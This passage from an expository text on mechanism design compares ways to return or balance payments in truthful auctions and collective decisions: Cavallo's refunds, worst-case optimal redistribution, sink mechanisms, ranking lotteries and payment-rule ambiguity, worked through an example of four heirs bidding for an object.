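Cavallo overstates his result when he claims that his refunds always leave participants with the most money possible among efficient, truthful mechanisms that treat everyone alike, never run a deficit and never make anyone worse off. If the bids are 10, 8, 0 and 0, his rule returns only 4 of the 8 collected, and another rule with these properties returns more.

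Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for the refunds that return the largest guaranteed share of the revenue. (VCG stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, and here means the pivot rule.) For one object and four bidders, the best refund is

(2 × second-highest other bid − third-highest other bid)/7.

This always returns at least 4/7 of the revenue. When the bids are 10, 8, 0 and 0, it returns about 4.57.

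To see why no rule can guarantee more than 4/7, consider only bids of 0 and 1. Let k be the guaranteed share, and let r₂ and r₃ be the refunds of a bidder who faces two or three bids of 1. A bidder who faces just one bid of 1 can't receive a refund, because there might be no revenue to pay for it. The other refunds must satisfy three conditions:

- With two bids of 1, the two other bidders get refunds, so 2r₂ ≥ k.
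- With four bids of 1, everybody gets the same refund, so 4r₃ ≥ k.
- With three bids of 1, the refunds can't exceed the revenue, so 3r₂ + r₃ ≤ 1.

Together these give 3k/2 + k/4 ≤ 1, so k is at most 4/7.

With n bidders, the best guaranteed share is 1 − (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1). For ten bidders this is 98.2 percent, compared with 80 percent under Cavallo's rule. Guo and Conitzer also study several identical objects and find that no positive share can be guaranteed if a bidder may value an additional object more than the one before.

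A rule with a better guarantee can still return less in some cases. If the heirs bid 10, 8, 6 and 4, Guo and Conitzer's rule returns about 5.43 of the 8 collected, while Cavallo's returns 7.

### Undominated refunds

A designer can at least avoid refunds that are needlessly small. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) compares Groves mechanisms that never run a deficit. One mechanism *individually dominates* another if no participant is ever worse off under it and some participant is sometimes better off. It *collectively dominates* the other if the participants' total utility is never lower and sometimes higher.

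A mechanism is individually undominated exactly when raising any one refund would cause a deficit at some profile. Cavallo's refunds for a single object pass this test. If the first heir had bid 6, the second- and third-highest bids would both have been 6 and no money would have been left over, so her refund can't be raised without causing a deficit.

The refunds with the best guarantee fail the test. When the other heirs bid 8, 6 and 4, at least 6/7 is left over whatever the first heir bids, so the designer could safely add that amount to her refund. If the designer instead adds to every heir's refund a quarter of the amount that is sure to be left over given the others' bids, the total left over falls from about 2.57 to 1.5. Guo and colleagues show that repeating this step leads towards an individually undominated mechanism. The guarantee of 4/7 still holds because refunds never fall.

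Even an individually undominated mechanism can be wasteful. One such mechanism for five bidders returns 1.5 when the bids are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, while Cavallo's returns the entire revenue of 2. The first mechanism never returns more in total than Cavallo's, but it sometimes gives a particular bidder more.

Guo and colleagues prove that the pivot rule is collectively undominated in public projects where everybody would pay the same share of the cost. With unequal cost shares, other Groves mechanisms can do better.

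### Ignoring one participant

To keep all the money in the group, the designer can choose one participant in advance, ignore that person's values, and run the pivot rule among the others. The ignored participant receives whatever the others pay. Nobody can gain by lying, because the person who receives the money has no influence on the decision.

Suppose three people value a project at 5, −2 and −2, for a total gain of 1. If the designer ignores the second person, the project goes ahead and the first person pays the second 2, which leaves the three with 3, 0 and −2. If the designer ignores the first person, the other two reject the project and the group loses the gain of 1.

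Under the conditions of Nath and Sandholm's theorem, described earlier, every truthful, exactly balanced mechanism must ignore at least one participant, whom they call a "sink". Their proof first shows that such a mechanism must maximize a weighted sum of the participants' values. If every weight were positive, the payments would fail to balance at some profile of values, so at least one weight must be zero.

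Ignoring one person, i, reduces the group's total value by at most M, the width of the interval of possible values, however large the group is. If outcome a is best for the others but b is best for the whole group, moving from a to b can't increase the others' total value, and it can increase i's value by at most M. Nath and Sandholm show that no mechanism of this kind has a smaller worst-case loss. This worst-case loss is 1/n of nM, the largest amount that could be at stake.

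Allowing a surplus or deficit doesn't help much. Without lotteries, if values have no limits and the designer counts both wrong decisions and budget imbalances as losses, the share lost in the worst case still can't shrink faster than 1/n.

Choosing the ignored person at random roughly halves the worst expected loss if there are only two outcomes, but doesn't reduce that loss if there are more outcomes than participants. More complex lotteries might do better. For two people and two outcomes, random choice can lose M/2 on average. Nath and Sandholm don't know the lowest achievable figure, but their computer calculations rule out losses below about M/5.

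Nath and Sandholm also tested random choice on ratings of films and jokes, treating each rating as a person's value for an outcome. The average loss was about 5 times smaller than the worst-case figure in groups of 10 and almost 100 times smaller in groups of 210. These numbers are probably optimistic for real decisions with high stakes. The average user had rated about 144 of more than 27,000 films, and Nath and Sandholm filled the gaps with random draws from other people's ratings of the same film, which makes strong disagreements between groups of users less likely to appear in the data.

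### Sometimes giving the object to a lower bidder

The four heirs can also ignore one heir, chosen at random. If they ignore the first heir, who bids highest, the second gets the object and pays the first heir 6. Otherwise the first heir gets the object and pays the ignored heir. The highest bidder therefore gets the object with probability 3/4 and the second-highest with probability 1/4. The expected value is 9.5, and no money leaves the family.

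*Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* improves on this for larger groups. A ranking mechanism gives the object to the bidder with the kth-highest bid with a fixed probability πₖ, and a higher rank never has a lower probability. If values can be anything from zero up to some limit, truthful payments that balance exactly and treat equal bidders equally exist if and only if

π₁ − (n − 1)π₂ + C(n − 1, 2)π₃ − C(n − 1, 3)π₄ + … = 0,

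where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The efficient rule, with π₁ = 1 and all other probabilities zero, fails this test.

For ten bidders, the condition sets a sum beginning π₁ − 9π₂ + 36π₃ − 84π₄ equal to zero. Ignoring one bidder at random satisfies it with π₁ = 0.9 and π₂ = 0.1. A higher π₁ is possible because the coefficient on π₄ is so large that a small π₄ offsets a much larger π₁. π₂ and π₃ must be at least as large as π₄, and setting all three to 1/60 satisfies the condition while giving the highest bidder a probability of 95 percent.

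| Bidders | Highest bidder's chance if one is ignored at random | Best ranking mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 12 | 91.7% | 98.1% |
| 14 | 92.9% | 99.4% |

With eight or fewer bidders, no ranking mechanism gives the highest bidder a better chance of getting the object than ignoring one bidder at random. For larger groups, the chance that the object goes to someone else falls very quickly. The highest bidder's chance of getting the object is also the guaranteed share of the greatest possible value, since the other bidders might have no use for it.

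Nobody loses by taking part in the best ranking mechanism, as long as an heir who leaves gives up any claim to the object. It is still unknown whether a mechanism whose probabilities also depend on the sizes of the bids could do better.

### The best trade without a subsidy

Refunds can't help a buyer and a seller, because efficient trade between them creates a deficit. When the buyer's value is 1 or 3 and the seller's cost is 0 or 2, the lottery described earlier avoids the deficit by reducing the probability of trade to 3/4 when the value and cost are (1,0) or (3,2).

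If all four profiles are equally likely, the average gain from trade is then (3 + 1.5)/4 = 1.125, compared with 1.25 if every worthwhile trade took place. No other lottery does better, because keeping both traders honest at (3,0) limits the sum of the two probabilities to 1.5. Without lotteries, each probability must be 0 or 1, so only one of the two trades can happen and the average gain is at most 1, which a fixed price achieves.

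Conitzer asks whether a computer can always solve such problems in polynomial time without using lotteries. The computer gets a list of each participant's possible types, their probabilities and the possible outcomes. It must find the mechanism with the highest average welfare among those that are truthful, exactly balanced and individually rational at every profile. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list.

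If the mechanism can use lotteries, a computer can design it efficiently for any fixed number of participants, because the task is then a linear program. Without lotteries, the computer must choose one outcome for each profile of types. Two participants with ten types each have 100 profiles, so with two outcomes there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible decision rules. Each rule is easy to check, but there are too many to check them all.

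Related problems suggest that either answer is possible. Without payments, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even when only one participant reports a type, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. If payments are allowed, need not balance and don't count as a loss, the pivot rule solves the problem immediately. Conitzer first wrote up the question for a research programme in 2015 and posted it publicly in October 2026. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published answer.

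When types are continuous, a fixed price can preserve much of the total value but may miss nearly all the gains from trade. Babaioff and colleagues cite results showing that, for independent values, a suitable fixed price achieves about 73.8 percent of the highest possible average value. This figure includes what the good is worth to a seller who keeps it, so if the seller values the good almost as much as the buyer does, most of the total value remains even without trade.

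The same figure implies that a lottery that wastes money can give the two traders at most about 1.355 times as much total value as the best exactly balanced mechanism. This total includes the value of the good if the seller keeps it. Nobody yet knows the exact maximum.

### Leaving the payment rule uncertain

Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, keeps both the efficient decision and exact budget balance by hiding how likely each of several payment rules is to be used. The designer publishes the rules before anyone bids. An outside event that neither the designer nor the bidders can influence selects one of them after the bids are in.

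For the four heirs, two rules are enough:

| Heir's bid | Pivot rule | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | pays 8 | pays 8 | pays 4 |
| 8 | pays 0 | pays 0 | receives 4 |
| 6 | pays 0 | receives 4 | pays 0 |
| 4 | pays 0 | receives 4 | pays 0 |

In general, rule A charges the first two heirs their pivot payments and splits the revenue between the other two. Rule B does the reverse. The designer assigns the heirs to these pairs before seeing the bids. Under either rule, the budget balances exactly and no heir pays more than his or her pivot payment.

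Suppose each heir knows nothing about how likely the rules are and judges every bid by its worst possible result, which economists call max–min behaviour. Each heir then evaluates bids exactly as under the pivot rule, so honesty is still best. Nobody loses, because neither rule ever charges more than the pivot rule. The same construction works for any truthful mechanism that never runs a deficit.

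This result depends heavily on how the heirs are assumed to behave. If they know that each rule has probability 1/2, each expects a quarter of the revenue, just as if they had agreed to split it equally. The second heir would then gain by bidding 9.9 instead of 8, because he would receive 4.95 under rule B and still pay nothing under rule A. Odahara points out that this lie helps any bidder who gives the more favourable rule some chance. A max–min bidder doesn't benefit, but only because he ignores what happens under that rule.

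The payments are larger when bidders have partial knowledge of the probabilities. In Odahara's example, three bidders have values of 9, 6 and 1, face three rules, and know that each rule has a probability of at least 4/15. One set of balanced rules that keeps them honest sometimes charges the winner 14 for an object she values at 9. No such set can avoid a payment or receipt of at least 11. As the bidders learn more about the probabilities, the necessary payments grow without limit.

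Knowing that every rule has some minimum probability also makes it impossible to protect everyone under every rule. The losing bidders get nothing of value, so any payment under any rule would leave them worse off. To keep their incentives unchanged, their payments must average zero under the probabilities they use, so they can't receive anything either. Exact balance then requires the winner to pay nothing, but her payments must average the second-highest bid.

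### Who bears the loss?

With refunds, the decision is still efficient, but the participants lose some money. This is often the best choice when an acceptable outsider, such as a charity, can receive what remains, because society then keeps the money that the group loses. If the group has to keep everything, ignoring a participant or using a ranking mechanism may be better.

For a single object, the table shows the largest possible loss as a share of the highest bidder's value, averaged over any lottery:

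| Bidders | Cavallo's refunds | Refunds with best guarantee | One bidder ignored at random | Best ranking mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 42.9% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% | 10% | 5% |
| 14 | 14.3% | 0.2% | 7.1% | 0.6% |

With up to five bidders, occasional mistakes cause a smaller worst-case loss than wasted money. With six or more, the best refunds have the smaller worst-case loss, even if nobody benefits from the leftover money. Guo and colleagues note that combining the two approaches can leave participants with more than any Groves mechanism does.

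For particular bids, which rule loses less depends on the gaps between them. Ignoring one of n bidders at random loses, on average, 1/n of the gap between the two highest bids, while Cavallo's refunds lose 2/n of the gap between the second and third highest. When four heirs bid 10, 8, 6 and 4, ignoring one at random loses 0.5 on average and Cavallo's refunds lose 1. The heir who bid 8 expects to gain 2 under the first rule and 1.5 under the second, and the other three expect the same under both.

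In public projects, the ignored person may bear a loss. If the designer ignores the third person in the project with values of 5, −2 and −2, that person receives 2 as compensation, but the second person loses 2 and receives nothing. This approach therefore suits groups whose members can't leave, and large groups in which one person's values rarely determine the decision.

Payment-rule ambiguity causes no loss if participants behave as Odahara assumes. If they don't, false reports may lead to the wrong decision. Odahara recommends using ambiguity mainly for settlements that happen once, or in changing conditions, where law or accounting rules forbid the organiser to keep any money. In a mechanism that runs every week, participants could learn how often each rule applies. Cavallo's refunds are safer there because honest reporting remains the best strategy whatever participants believe about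 the probabilities.
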